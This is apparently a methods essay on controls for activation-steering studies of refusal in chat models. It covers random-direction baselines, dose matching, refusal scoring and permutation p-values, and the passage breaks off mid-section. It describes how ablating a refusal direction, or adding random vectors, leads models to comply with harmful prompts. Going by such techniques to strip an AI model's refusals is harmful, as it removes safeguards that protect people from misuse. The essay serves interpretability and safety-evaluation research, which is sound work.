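# Control baselines for activation steering experiments on refusal behavior

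## Refusal steering and the claims drawn from it

Chat models decline some requests. For example, a model will usually refuse to explain how to break into a building, but it will suggest a reading list. Developers teach models to refuse through fine-tuning, which is further training after the model has learned to predict text. Researchers want to know what inside the network produces this behavior.

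Activation steering is one of the simpler ways to test which concepts a model uses when deciding whether to refuse a request. A researcher adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations while it runs and counts refusals. If refusals rise or fall, the usual conclusion is that the model represents some concept, such as harm or refusal itself, and uses it in that decision. But a large enough vector may change the model's output regardless of what the vector represents. Controls are comparison runs that distinguish between these explanations, and the ones a study needs depend on its exact claim.

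### The residual stream and the two interventions

A language model of the transformer type splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For every token it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. Write $x_i^{(l)}$ for the vector of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$. It begins as a stored vector for that token. Each layer then adds the output of an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a small network (the MLP) that works on one token at a time:

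$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token. Because each layer only adds to the vectors it receives, a vector that a researcher inserts at layer 12 is still present at layer 13 unless a later component cancels it.

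Before a chat model processes an instruction, software wraps it in a chat template. A marker before the instruction opens the user's turn, and markers after it close that turn and open the assistant's turn. The tokens after the instruction are a natural place to take measurements, because by then the model has processed the whole request but has not started its reply.

The standard recipe for a refusal vector comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They run a model on a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, record the residual stream at a given layer and token position, average within each set, and subtract:

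$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

This vector is the difference-in-means direction. Its length is also informative because it is the distance between the two averages. The prompts are sorted by whether the instruction is harmful, and the formula doesn't take into account whether the model refused, so calling the vector a "refusal direction" already assumes more than its construction shows.

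Researchers then do one of two things with the vector. Activation addition puts it into the residual stream:

$$x' = x + c\,r$$

Here $c$ sets the strength, and a negative $c$ reverses the direction. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this general form. The 2024 experiment set $c$ to 1 and added the vector at every token position, but only at the layer the vector came from.

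Directional ablation removes whatever part of the activation already lies along the direction. With $\hat{r}$ for the same vector scaled to length one,

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}x$$

The product $\hat{r}^{\top}x$ measures how much of $x$ points along $\hat{r}$, and the formula subtracts that component. Arditi and colleagues applied it at every layer and token position so that the direction could not reappear in later layers.

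Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions, with $x = (3, 4)$, and the vector were $r = (5, 0)$. Adding $r$ gives $(8, 4)$, and ablating its direction gives $(0, 4)$. The group's earlier post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, also called its intervention adding, but it set the component along the direction to its average value on harmful prompts. If that average were 6, the result would be $(6, 4)$. These interventions change $x$ by different amounts, so a paper that reports only that it "added the refusal direction" doesn't describe the intervention precisely enough for a control to copy it.

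### The 2024 experiment

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they used 128 harmful and 128 harmless training instructions to build one candidate vector for each layer and post-instruction position, then kept the candidate that did best on a small validation set.

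They tested ablation on the 100 harmful instructions in JailbreakBench, a public dataset covering topics from harassment to malware and fraud. The models refused nearly all of these without intervention, but ablating the direction lowered refusal rates and led the models to produce unsafe text. They tested addition on 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday requests that the models normally answer. With the vector added, the models refused these too. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list three health benefits of yoga, stating that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". With 100 prompts per test, the standard error on any one refusal rate is at most five percentage points, so sampling noise does not explain changes this large.

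According to the post, if many kinds of harmful request all lead to one intermediate feature that triggers refusal, then erasing that feature should block refusals and injecting it should cause them. Both tests gave the expected result. The post calls the injection result unsurprising, since earlier work had already raised refusals on harmless prompts by adding a harmfulness direction, though only by 8 percentage points in the model that work used. The new findings were that ablation blocked refusals and that it did so across so many models.

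The basic effect also appears in newer models, though its size depends on the model. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, found that a single direction was enough to induce and suppress safety refusals in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, but that even five directions could not reliably control refusals caused by an instruction to refuse everything. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), adding a refusal direction raised refusals in a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model, with a large increase in the Llama model and a fairly small one in the Gemma model. Models that reason at length before answering are harder to steer this way, according to *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026).

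### How to score a refusal

All of these results depend on classifying thousands of replies as refusals or non-refusals. Four measures are commonly used, and steering makes each of them less reliable.

The oldest way to score refusals is phrase matching. Arditi and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of twelve strings, such as "I'm sorry", "As an AI" or "I cannot", anywhere in the text. In one of their examples of scoring errors, a model asked to prove that the Earth is flat explained that it isn't, but the reply counted as compliance because it contained no listed phrase. In another, the reply opened with "I cannot provide" but then supplied what the user wanted, and it counted as a refusal.

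How often this happens varies a lot. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared phrase matching with human labels on replies to XSTest, a set of prompts that mixes unsafe requests with innocent ones that look similar. Phrase matching agreed with the human labelers on 90.0% of the replies where they agreed with each other. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested a longer phrase list on 200 replies from 32 models. Of the replies the list flagged as refusals, 93.0% were refusals, but it missed 41 of the 94 refusals in the sample, mostly because the models had declined in indirect language.

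In steering experiments, phrase-matching errors are worse than ordinary noise. Joad and colleagues also found that steering along different refusal-related vectors changes how a model refuses more than whether it does. If a vector moves a model from "I cannot help with that" to a request for clarification, a phrase matcher would record fewer refusals.

A judge model, meaning a second language model that labels the reply, handles wording better. In the XSTest comparison, the labels from WildGuard, a classifier trained for this, matched the human consensus on 96.3% of replies, excluding the roughly 11% of all replies on which the human annotators disagreed. With those included, agreement drops to 89.5%. The hard cases are half-refusals, in which the reply states a limitation and then helps a bit, or asks what the user meant.

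Partial refusals are a recurring problem when researchers check a judge's labels. In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), GPT-4o agreed with a human on 248 of 250 replies, and in both disagreements the judge labeled the reply a partial refusal while the human labeled it a full refusal. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) had to rewrite its judge's instructions because the judge initially counted partial refusals as refusals. In practice, the judge's prompt defines what counts as a refusal, so anyone comparing a steering vector with a control should settle on that prompt before looking at results from either.

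Some judges measure whether a reply is safe, not whether it is a refusal. Arditi and colleagues used one of these, Llama Guard 2, alongside phrase matching. It is a useful second check on ablation because the two scores disagree when a reply contains neither a refusal phrase nor harmful content, as with the flat-Earth answer. But a "safe" label does not show that the model refused, since gibberish is also safe.

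Harm judges may also be unreliable on unusual text. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), human annotators rechecked several judges' verdicts on replies to adversarial prompts and found that the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. The annotators saw only replies that an automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, so the sample excluded the plain refusals that any judge gets right, and the result overstates how bad judges are on a typical batch. Still, the paper attributes the errors partly to attacks making the text unlike what the judges were trained on, and heavy steering does that too. The choice of judge can also change the direction of a finding. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which tests a safety patch for fine-tuned models, rescored the same replies with each of three judges separately, and for some of the smaller models the patch's effect changed sign depending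 on the judge.

Next comes the coherence check. A steered model that produces word salad has stopped refusing, and without a check it counts as a success for ablation. Wang and colleagues build the check into the score. Let $M(r)$ be 1 if reply $r$ is a refusal and $Q(r)$ be 1 if it is coherent. Then over $n$ replies

$$S_{\text{add}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum M(r)\,Q(r), \qquad S_{\text{abl}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum \big(1 - M(r)\big)\,Q(r)$$

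A broken reply scores zero under either intervention. This penalty is needed because steering can make replies much less coherent. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that mean coherence fell to 49.3 when models were steered towards a range of traits, compared with about 88 when they were prompted for the same traits. The steered replies also drifted off topic, which a coherence check alone would miss. The combined score can't distinguish a model that goes back to refusing from one that becomes incoherent, because it falls in both cases. Wang and colleagues therefore also report the share of incoherent replies, and on Qwen they grey out the runs where ablating three or five directions began to break the text.

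The last measure skips the reply. Most models open their refusals with the same few words; in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), 87 of one Qwen model's 91 refusals began "I'm sorry, but I". So one can read off the probability that the model's very next token starts a refusal. Arditi and colleagues list for each model family a set $\mathcal{R}$ of such opening tokens, add up their probabilities $p_t$, and take the log-odds:

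$$P_{\text{refusal}} = \sum_{t \in \mathcal{R}} p_t, \qquad \text{margin} = \log\frac{P_{\text{refusal}}}{1 - P_{\text{refusal}}}$$

Computing this refusal margin takes one pass through the model and no generated text, which matters when a study has hundreds of control directions to run. The margin also reflects changes too small to affect the refusal rate. If a vector raises the refusal probability on a prompt from 0.001 to 0.1, the margin rises from about −6.9 to −2.2, but a model that always picks its most likely token will probably answer as before, leaving the refusal rate at zero.

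However, the margin measures only how a response opens. For the Gemma and Llama-3 models in the 2024 experiment, $\mathcal{R}$ contained only the token "I", which can begin either "I cannot" or "I'd be glad to". A vector that only makes a model use the first person more would therefore raise the margin. Measuring the opening also misses refusals that begin differently. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which used the probability of "I can't" in a Llama model, reports that this opening covers about 88% of refusals.

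A sensible arrangement is to use the margin for the many control runs and a judge with a coherence check for the main comparison. It would also have people label a sample of replies from both the steered runs and the control runs, because validating a judge on unsteered text gives little evidence of how it behaves on steered text.

### Four claims

A study with a trustworthy score can report that steering changed refusals. People then make four different claims about that result, often shifting from one to another within a paragraph.

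1. The intervention changes refusals.
2. This direction changes them more than other directions do at an equal dose, where dose means the size of the intervention.
3. The effect is due to the concept that gives the vector its name.
4. The model itself uses this representation when it decides whether to refuse.

In their main results, Arditi and colleagues show convincingly that the intervention changes refusals. They describe the direction as necessary and sufficient for refusal, which is fair if it means that removing the direction stops refusals and adding it produces them.

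Showing that the refusal direction is special requires comparing it with a baseline, and the choice of baseline can unintentionally bias the result. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) argues, for a related method, that beating an arbitrary baseline, or one run at an unmatched default strength, is not convincing.

Arditi and colleagues are more careful than many who cite them about what concept the vectors represent. They call "refusal direction" a functional description and allow that the vectors might represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing a person could name. The yoga reply, in which the model invented a hazard as it declined, shows why this is hard to tell. The vector could have injected the idea of harm, which then led the model to refuse. Or it could have injected "refuse now", and the model may have added the hazard as an excuse because its training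 tied refusals to talk of harm.

The strongest claim drawn from refusal steering is about how the model itself produces refusals, and steering alone cannot establish it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as an example. Predicting refusals from a layer's activations shows an association, and changing refusals by changing those activations shows the effect of an intervention under the tested conditions. Neither shows that the layer holds *the* refusal mechanism. In the paper's terms, a steering vector is a control handle, and claiming that the model represents the concept means claiming that the handle is also a variable in the model's own computation. The vector might instead mix several concepts, be one of many that work equally well, or act through a shortcut the model never uses without steering. A survey, *Understanding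 AI from the Inside* (2026), also concludes that steering is evidence of causal influence but should not by itself be treated as an explanation of the mechanism.

Ablation has an advantage over addition because it only removes part of the model's own activations and introduces nothing foreign. But it shows only that refusals fail when the direction is removed from every layer at once, which also removes anything else that shares the direction. Joshi and colleagues would not call the direction necessary on this evidence, because necessity concerns what would have happened on a particular prompt with everything else held fixed.

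Conversely, a model's activations can contain information that doesn't steer its behavior. In *Representation Without Control* (2026), a direction cleanly separated prompts about closed financial outcomes from prompts about open ones, including new prompts, but adding it hardly changed the model's risk-taking.

Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that the wording of roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method showed. They call the study a pilot and attribute much of the mismatch to unsettled vocabulary. But the difference between "adding this vector raised refusals" and "the model represents harm and uses it to refuse" is more than wording, because the second claim needs further premises.

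### From the first claim to the fourth

The inference drawn from refusal steering has eight steps. The first two establish that steering changes refusals at all, and the other six extend this to stronger claims.

1. The score tracks refusing. The steered replies are still coherent, and a reader would call the counted ones refusals. Plotting coherence beside refusals as the strength rises tests this.
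2. The effect appears on held-out prompts, ones that played no part in building the vector or in choosing its layer, token position or strength.
3. Other directions do much less. Many randomly drawn vectors give a spread of effects, the null distribution, and the steering vector has to fall well outside it.
4. Those random vectors delivered the same dose. Equal length is the usual match, and comparing how far each one disturbs the model on unrelated text is a stricter one. If premises 1 to 4 hold, the direction is special.
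5. The labels matter. A vector built from the same examples after a random swap of their labels should lose most of the effect.
6. The effect follows the amount and the sign: more of the vector gives more refusals, and subtracting it gives fewer.
7. Vectors for other concepts do not do the same job. A vector for the user's apparent identity, for instance, should not move refusals as far at the same dose, unless that identity is what the study is about. If premises 5 to 7 hold as well, the named concept is a good candidate for the cause.
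8. In ordinary runs, with nobody intervening, the model writes this direction into its residual stream and later layers read it on the way to a refusal. Tests of this have to look at the unsteered computation, because, as *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) illustrates with a constructed example, a successful intervention can bypass that computation altogether.

Any of these premises can fail while the others hold. For example, the harmful training prompts in the 2024 experiment came from collections of misuse requests and the harmless ones from Alpaca, so the two sets probably differ in style and typical phrasing as well as in harm. Shuffling the labels removes all these differences at once. A vector that carried only the style of the misuse requests could therefore beat its shuffled version by a wide margin, and only premise 7 would prevent the conclusion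 that it represents harm.

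## Random directions as the baseline

Comparing a steered model with the same model without steering can't show that the chosen direction matters. Adding the vector also causes a large disturbance of a kind absent from training, which could itself change the model's behavior.

The problem is worse for refusal studies because they tend to start from refusal rates near 0% or 100%. If a chat model refuses every prompt in a harmful set, an intervention can only lower the refusal rate or leave it unchanged. On harmless prompts, which the same model nearly always answers, the rate has almost no room to fall. A researcher who subtracts a vector on the harmful set and adds it on the harmless set will therefore see the predicted changes in both tests, whatever the vector represents, as long as it is large enough to change the refusal rates.

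A random-direction baseline repeats the steering experiment with directions that represent nothing in particular. The researcher draws each coordinate of a vector independently from the same zero-mean Gaussian distribution, which makes every direction equally likely, and then rescales the vector to the length of the steering vector. The researcher applies this norm-matched random direction at the same layer and token positions as the steering vector. Repeating this with many random directions gives a null distribution to compare with the steering vector's effect, rather than a single number.

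### What random directions do to refusals

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) measured this baseline at scale in *The Rogue Scalpel*. They wanted to warn that steering for harmless purposes can erode a model's safeguards, but their data also show what happens in a refusal experiment when the vector has no meaning.

They tested open-weight chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on the 100 harmful prompts of JailbreakBench. Without steering, the models complied with none of the prompts. They set the strength of each vector to between 0.25 and 2 times the average norm of the residual stream at the steered layer, and added the vector at every token of the prompt and the reply except special tokens such as the template's turn markers. The models always generated the most likely next token, so differences between runs came from the vectors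 and not from random sampling.

The first experiment used a single prompt, a request for bomb-making instructions, and 1,000 random directions. At twice the average length, 18% of the directions made Llama-3.1-8B comply. For Falcon3-7B, the rate peaked at 3%, at 0.75 times the average length, because stronger vectors made its replies incoherent. In Llama, the effect was largest in the middle layers and dropped sharply in the late ones. Researchers therefore have to measure a random baseline on their own model, at the layer and strength they use, rather than take one from another paper.

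The second experiment used all 100 prompts, again with 1,000 random directions per model, at the middle layer. It used milder strengths that left general ability mostly intact. At 0.75 times the average length, for example, Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell by less than 1%. Across all direction-prompt pairs, Llama complied 4.6% of the time, and Qwen2.5-7B, at 0.5 times the average length, complied 3.8% of the time.

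*The Rogue Scalpel* reported harmful compliance of 2–27% under random steering in its first preprint, from September 2025. The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version gives 1–13%, which is the figure to use.

The reported gap between random and meaningful directions has also narrowed. Korznikov and colleagues also steered Llama with features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations as a sum of a few active features, each with its own direction and often a readable label. In the 2025 version, these features scored 2–4 points above random directions, but according to the 2026 abstract, the two have comparable potential for harm. On the bomb-making prompt, features still produced 1–4 points more compliance than random directions at the same layer and strength. On the full set, both averaged 4.6%, but this comparison is rough because the features were added at layer 19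 and the random directions at the middle layer.

The most effective of the 1,000 features broke refusal on 35 of the 100 prompts, and its label was about modal verbs. Directions with no meaning can also have large effects, so probably some directions in any thousand will happen to be disruptive. Someone who tested only that feature might have concluded instead that Llama uses grammatical mood to decide what to refuse.

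These rates depend on the scoring rule. The judge model marked a reply as unsafe only if it gave harmful content that answered the request, and it marked incoherent, repetitive or irrelevant text as safe. A study that used phrase matching without a coherence check would find a random baseline higher than 4.6% on the same replies. The judge's errors are a smaller concern. When people rechecked 100 Llama replies that the judge had flagged, one for each prompt, they agreed with it on 94. The group didn't estimate how many harmful replies the judge missed.

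### Could the random directions be refusal directions by accident?

The geometry of high-dimensional spaces makes it unlikely that some of the random vectors happened to point against the refusal direction, though it may not rule out more complex versions of this explanation.

Take a fixed direction $\hat{r}$ of length one and a random direction $u$, also of length one, in $d$ dimensions. Rotate the axes so that $\hat{r}$ is the first axis. The cosine of the angle between them is then just the first coordinate of $u$. Since $u$ has length one, its squared coordinates add up to 1, and since no axis is special, each has the same expected value:

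$$u_1^2 + u_2^2 + \dots + u_d^2 = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad E[u_1^2] = \frac{1}{d}, \qquad \mathrm{SD}(\cos\theta) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so the cosine between a random direction and the refusal direction has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. Roughly 95% of random directions have a cosine between −0.031 and 0.031, and only one or two in 1,000 fall outside ±0.05. Adding a random vector 0.75 times as long as the average activation typically moves the activation along the refusal direction by 0.75/64, or about 1.2%, of that average length. Yet 387 of the 1,000 random directions broke at least five prompts in Llama, and 313 did in Qwen.

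(The same geometry makes ablation a poor setting for this control. Ablating a random direction typically removes about 1/64 of the activation's length, so the model is barely disturbed, and a failure to change refusals shows very little.)

Korznikov and colleagues also rejected alignment with the refusal direction as the main mechanism, because the 30 features that broke the most prompts had a mean cosine of 0.027 with that direction.

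The 387 is less striking than it looks. If every direction had the same 4.6% chance of breaking every prompt, about 49% of directions would break five or more out of 100 by luck. For Qwen, at 3.8%, it would be 33%. So the counts mostly reflect the average rate and don't reveal hundreds of special directions. In Llama, the actual share is below the calculated one, so some directions evidently break many prompts while others break few. Strong alignment still can't explain an average of 4.6%, because almost no random direction is strongly aligned.

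The mean cosine of 0.027 is small but larger than chance predicts. The average of 30 random cosines should fall within about 0.006 of zero. If the reported figure averages absolute values instead, chance predicts about 0.012. Either way, the harmful features overlap with the refusal direction slightly more than random directions would. This overlap doesn't seem to explain their potency, however. The seven features that the paper lists individually each broke 25 to 35 prompts, but their average absolute cosine is 0.013, and the most potent one has a cosine of 0.005.

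A weaker version of the skeptic's idea is harder to dismiss. Some prompts may sit so close to the boundary between refusing and complying that a push of 1% along the refusal direction is enough. If so, random directions that point slightly against refusal should break prompts more often than directions that point slightly toward it, and a direction that breaks one borderline prompt should tend to break the others. Korznikov and colleagues published cosines only for the features, so the first prediction remains untested. The second fails in their data, where a random direction that broke a prompt in one category of harm was rarely more likely than usual to break a prompt in another.

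A cosine measured at layer 16 describes alignment only at that layer. The later layers are nonlinear and could turn a push in an unrelated direction into a drop along the refusal direction. In that case, random vectors would work through the refusal direction without being aligned with it at layer 16. One could test this by adding a random vector while holding the refusal component in every later layer at its unsteered value. If refusals came back, that would indicate that the random vector acts through the refusal direction. Korznikov and colleagues suggest only that the vectors interfere with the nonlinear processing that forms a refusal, which is compatible with this explanation and with others.

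Alignment with the refusal direction still matters for vectors that researchers build on purpose. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), which covers six models from three families, reports that a concept vector's effect on safety correlates with its overlap with the refusal direction. Depending on the concept, steering raised the success rate of jailbreak prompts by up to 57% or lowered it by up to 50%. In one Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, a vector for "self-awareness" raised compliance with harmful requests from 4% to 42%. Concept vectors come from the model's own activations and can overlap with the refusal direction far more than a random vector does. A cosine of 0.3 would be 19 standard deviations from the mean for random vectors. A study that steers with a named concept should therefore report the concept vector's cosine with the refusal direction along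 with its random baseline, because the vector may have a larger effect than random ones only because of that overlap.

### How many directions to draw

Suppose the steering vector were no better than a random one. If we ranked it together with $B$ random directions by how much each changes refusals, it would be equally likely to land at any rank, and it would come first with probability $1/(B+1)$. Let $k$ be the number of random directions that do at least as much as the steering vector. The p-value, which is the probability of a rank this high or higher under that supposition, is

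$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

The 1 in the numerator counts the steering vector itself. Without it, $p$ would be 0 whenever no random direction did as well as the steering vector, and a finite number of draws cannot justify that value.

The formula puts a floor under the p-value that has nothing to do with the size of the effect:

| Random directions drawn | $p$ if none does as well | $p$ if one does as well |
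|---|---|---|
| 1 | .50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | .25 | .50 |
| 20 | .048 | .095 |
| 99 | .010 | .020 |
| 999 | .001 | .002 |

Three random directions can never give a significant result at the usual .05 level, even if the steering vector stops every refusal and the random ones stop none. Twenty can, but only if the steering vector has a larger effect than all of them. Ninety-nine is a reasonable default when the score is the refusal margin. With a judge model, 99 directions and 100 prompts mean 9,900 replies to generate and label.

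A study that runs many tests needs more random draws. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, a study of whether models carry information about events in a story before writing them, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of formula with 10,000 resamples of their data, so the lowest possible p-value was about .0001. One of their side analyses contained 1,300 tests, and correcting for that many required a p-value below about .00004 for even the first result to pass. As they point out, no effect of any size could have passed. A refusal study can have the same problem if it tries a vector at 12 layers. The threshold becomes .05 divided by 12, or about .0042, and reaching it takes at least 239 random directions at each layer.

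The ranking argument also depends on selecting the steering vector and the random directions in the same way. If a researcher picks the steering vector as the best of several hundred candidates but doesn't select among random directions, the steering vector has an advantage that the p-value doesn't account for.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a team builds a vector for suspicion of the user and tests it on 100 held-out harmful prompts, all of which the model refuses without steering. When they subtract the vector, the model refuses 82 of them.

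The unsteered model refused every prompt, so responses could only change in the predicted direction. The responses to 18 prompts did change, which would have a probability of about 1 in 260,000 of all going that way if changes in both directions were equally likely. That assumption fails here, so the small probability does not make the result decisive.

The team then adds 20 random directions of the same length, one at a time, and counts how many of the 100 refusals each one costs:

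0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 13, 19, 24

The suspicion vector lowers refusals more than a typical random direction, which lowers them by about 6.6. But two of the 20 random directions do at least as much as the suspicion vector, so $p = (1+2)/(20+1) = .14$. The team can still claim that subtracting the vector lowers refusals, but not that the effect has anything to do with suspicion.

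The p-value would be .048 whether the vector removed 25 refusals or 60, even though no random direction would come close to 60. It therefore helps to report the spread of the random effects too. Their standard deviation here is 6.2, so 25 lost refusals would be about 3 standard deviations above the random average and 60 would be almost 9.

### Variation over directions and variation over prompts

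It is tempting to think that more prompts would have settled the matter. They would not, because the counts in the example vary for two separate reasons. Write $y_{ij}$ for whether direction $i$ costs the refusal on prompt $j$, and split it up as

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + e_{ij}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$ is how disruptive the direction is in general, $b_j$ is how fragile the refusal on that prompt is in general, and $e_{ij}$ covers what is peculiar to the pairing. If a study averages over $I$ directions and $J$ prompts, the variance of its estimate is

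$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{I} + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{IJ}$$

More prompts shrink the second and third terms but do not change $\sigma_a^2/I$. With one random direction, $I$ is 1, so this term equals the full variance between directions, however many prompts the study uses.

In the invented example, 20 equally disruptive directions would still give different counts on 100 prompts by chance, with a standard deviation of at most 2.5. The observed standard deviation is 6.2. Subtracting the smaller variance from the larger and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 5.7 percentage points for the real differences between directions. With 1,000 prompts, the standard deviation due to chance would fall to at most 0.8 points, but the 5.7 points due to real differences would not change.

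The choice of prompts matters just as much. In Korznikov and colleagues' full experiment, random directions made Llama comply with 13% of requests in the fraud and deception category but only 0.1% in the categories of economic harm and sexual content. A prompt set heavy on fraud would have a much higher random baseline than one without it. Their 18% for Llama at double strength was measured with 1,000 directions but on only one prompt, a request for bomb-making instructions. This half of the problem is easy to fix by running the steering vector and the random directions on the same prompts, so that $b_j$ cancels out of the comparison.

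### Studies with a single random direction

*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) is a careful study, but its use of one random direction leaves some questions open. The researchers tested three models that accept images, asking them questions that the image couldn't answer, such as questions with a false premise. For each model, they built a direction by subtracting the average activation on questions it answered from the average on questions it refused. Unlike the harmful-minus-harmless vector, this direction is based on the model's own behavior. They tested it on 900 new questions about 176 images, under seven conditions that varied whether an instruction came with the question, what it said, and where it was placed.

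Adding the direction raised refusals in all 21 combinations of model and condition, by 1.1 to 15.1 percentage points. As controls, the group ran one norm-matched random direction per model, in two of the seven conditions, and one direction built from shuffled labels. The real direction raised refusals more than either control in every comparison, by 4.9 to 11.9 points, and none of the 12 confidence intervals included zero.

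Those intervals come from resampling the images, so they show that the result would probably hold for other images but give no information about other random directions. In each model, the real direction outranked a single random draw, which on its own gives a p-value of .50. If the real direction were no better than random, it would outrank the draw in all three models one time in eight. The second condition doesn't add to this count because it reuses the same random vector. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that one seed and two conditions don't amount to a null distribution.

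The random directions also affected refusals. Without steering, the three models refused 14%, 27% and 35% of the questions, so refusals could rise or fall. The random direction lowered them in all six cases, by 0.1 to 3.6 points, calculated by subtracting the real direction's lead over the unsteered model from its lead over the random one. In the case with the largest drop, the real direction produced 8.3 points more refusals than no steering and 11.9 points more than the random direction, so the random direction's effect accounted for nearly a third of the 11.9-point gap. Other random draws might have widened or narrowed that gap by an unknown amount.

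Jung and colleagues found a larger effect of this kind in stories rather than refusals. They steered a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model along a direction that predicts whether the next event in a story will be social, meaning that it changes how characters relate to each other. Their control was one random vector exactly perpendicular to that direction, with 100 stories per condition. The random vector lowered the share of social events by 6.6 points at the second-highest strength (95% interval 1.9 to 11.2) and by 7.8 points at the highest. Because the vector was perpendicular to the social direction, chance alignment at the point where it was added can't explain the drop.

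This side effect is large enough to change which intervention looks stronger. At the second-highest strength, adding the social direction raised the share of social events by 17.1 points over the unsteered model, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24.4, so subtraction looks stronger. The random vector lowered the share by 6.6 points. Measured against that baseline, addition raised the share by 23.7 points and subtraction lowered it by 17.8, so addition looks stronger. The basic finding holds with either baseline, since both effects keep their sign. But the comparison between them depends on one random vector, and a single draw can't show whether a 6.6-point drop is typical for a push of this strength or specific to that direction.

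## Giving the control the same dose

A random direction is a fair control only if it disturbs the model about as much as the steering vector does. If it disturbs the model less, the steering vector will probably change refusal more than the control does, regardless of what the vector represents.

The random controls in the previous section had the same length as the vector they were compared with. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* compared random directions with an abstention direction, using one generation run per strength. Only the abstention direction produced a clear trend in how often the model declined to answer. The paper draws the usual conclusion from such a control, that the effect comes from the direction's orientation and not from the size of the perturbation. That follows if size means length, but two vectors of equal length can change a model's output by very different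 amounts, so a study has to decide what "the same dose" means.

| What the study makes equal | What the control copies | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | The length of the added vector | How far the vector turns the activation, and how much the output changes |
| Layers and token positions | Where the addition happens | Length, unless the study matches it too, and the change in output |
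| Off-target KL | The average shift in next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts | Length, and the shift on the prompts in the refusal test |

### Equal length

Suppose a researcher adds a vector of length 1 to an activation of length 1. If the vector is orthogonal to the activation, the sum has length $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.41$ and points 45 degrees away from the activation. If the vector is aligned with the activation, the sum has length 2 and points the same way as the activation.

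Most current models rescale each activation to a standard length before each attention or MLP step. This removes most of the effect of lengthening the activation but keeps the full effect of turning it. Adding a vector that points in the same direction as the activation changes nothing at the last layer, where only the rescaling and the conversion into probabilities remain. It still has some effect at earlier layers, because what later layers add is small compared with the longer activation.

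Random directions are nearly orthogonal to any activation, so at this strength they turn it by about 45 degrees whether added or subtracted. A steering vector with a cosine of 0.3 to the activation, however, would turn it by 36 degrees when added and 54 degrees when subtracted. The same set of random directions would then be slightly too strong a control for addition and slightly too weak for subtraction.

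Length is still a useful first approximation. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters toward and away from seven behaviors, including refusal. Across 56 steering settings, vectors that were longer relative to the typical activation did more damage to the models' predictions of ordinary text, with a rank correlation of 0.82. But the same relative length had different effects at different depths. Raj also added vectors for one behavior, always at 20% of the typical activation length, and measured the other six. Their scores moved by about 0.036 on average when the vector was added 42% of the way through the model, and by 0.006 to 0.016 at the six other depths tested. A random baseline from one layer therefore can't replace a baseline at another, even at the same relative length.

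### Equal layers and token positions

The control should act at exactly the same layers and tokens as the steering vector, because additions at several layers accumulate in a way that depends on the vectors.

Suppose a study adds the same vector, of length 1, at each of 32 layers. The total has length 32 unless later components cancel some of what was added. If the control instead adds a new random vector of length 1 at each layer, the 32 vectors are nearly orthogonal, so their sum has a length of only about $\sqrt{32} \approx 5.7$. The control matches the length of each addition but gets less than a fifth of the total. Drawing one random direction and reusing it at every layer avoids this.

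The dose also depends on which token positions receive the vector. A vector added to every token of a long prompt changes many of the attention inputs to the first word of the reply, while a vector added only to the last token changes one. When an intervention's strength varies from token to token, matching the average strength isn't enough. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), which studies how models track the hidden state of a random process, gives its random direction the same magnitude as the real intervention at each position.

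### Equal change in the output

The strictest of the three matches compares what the vectors do to the model's predictions. The researcher picks a set of reference prompts that have nothing to do with refusal, runs the model with and without the vector, and measures the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of next-token probabilities:

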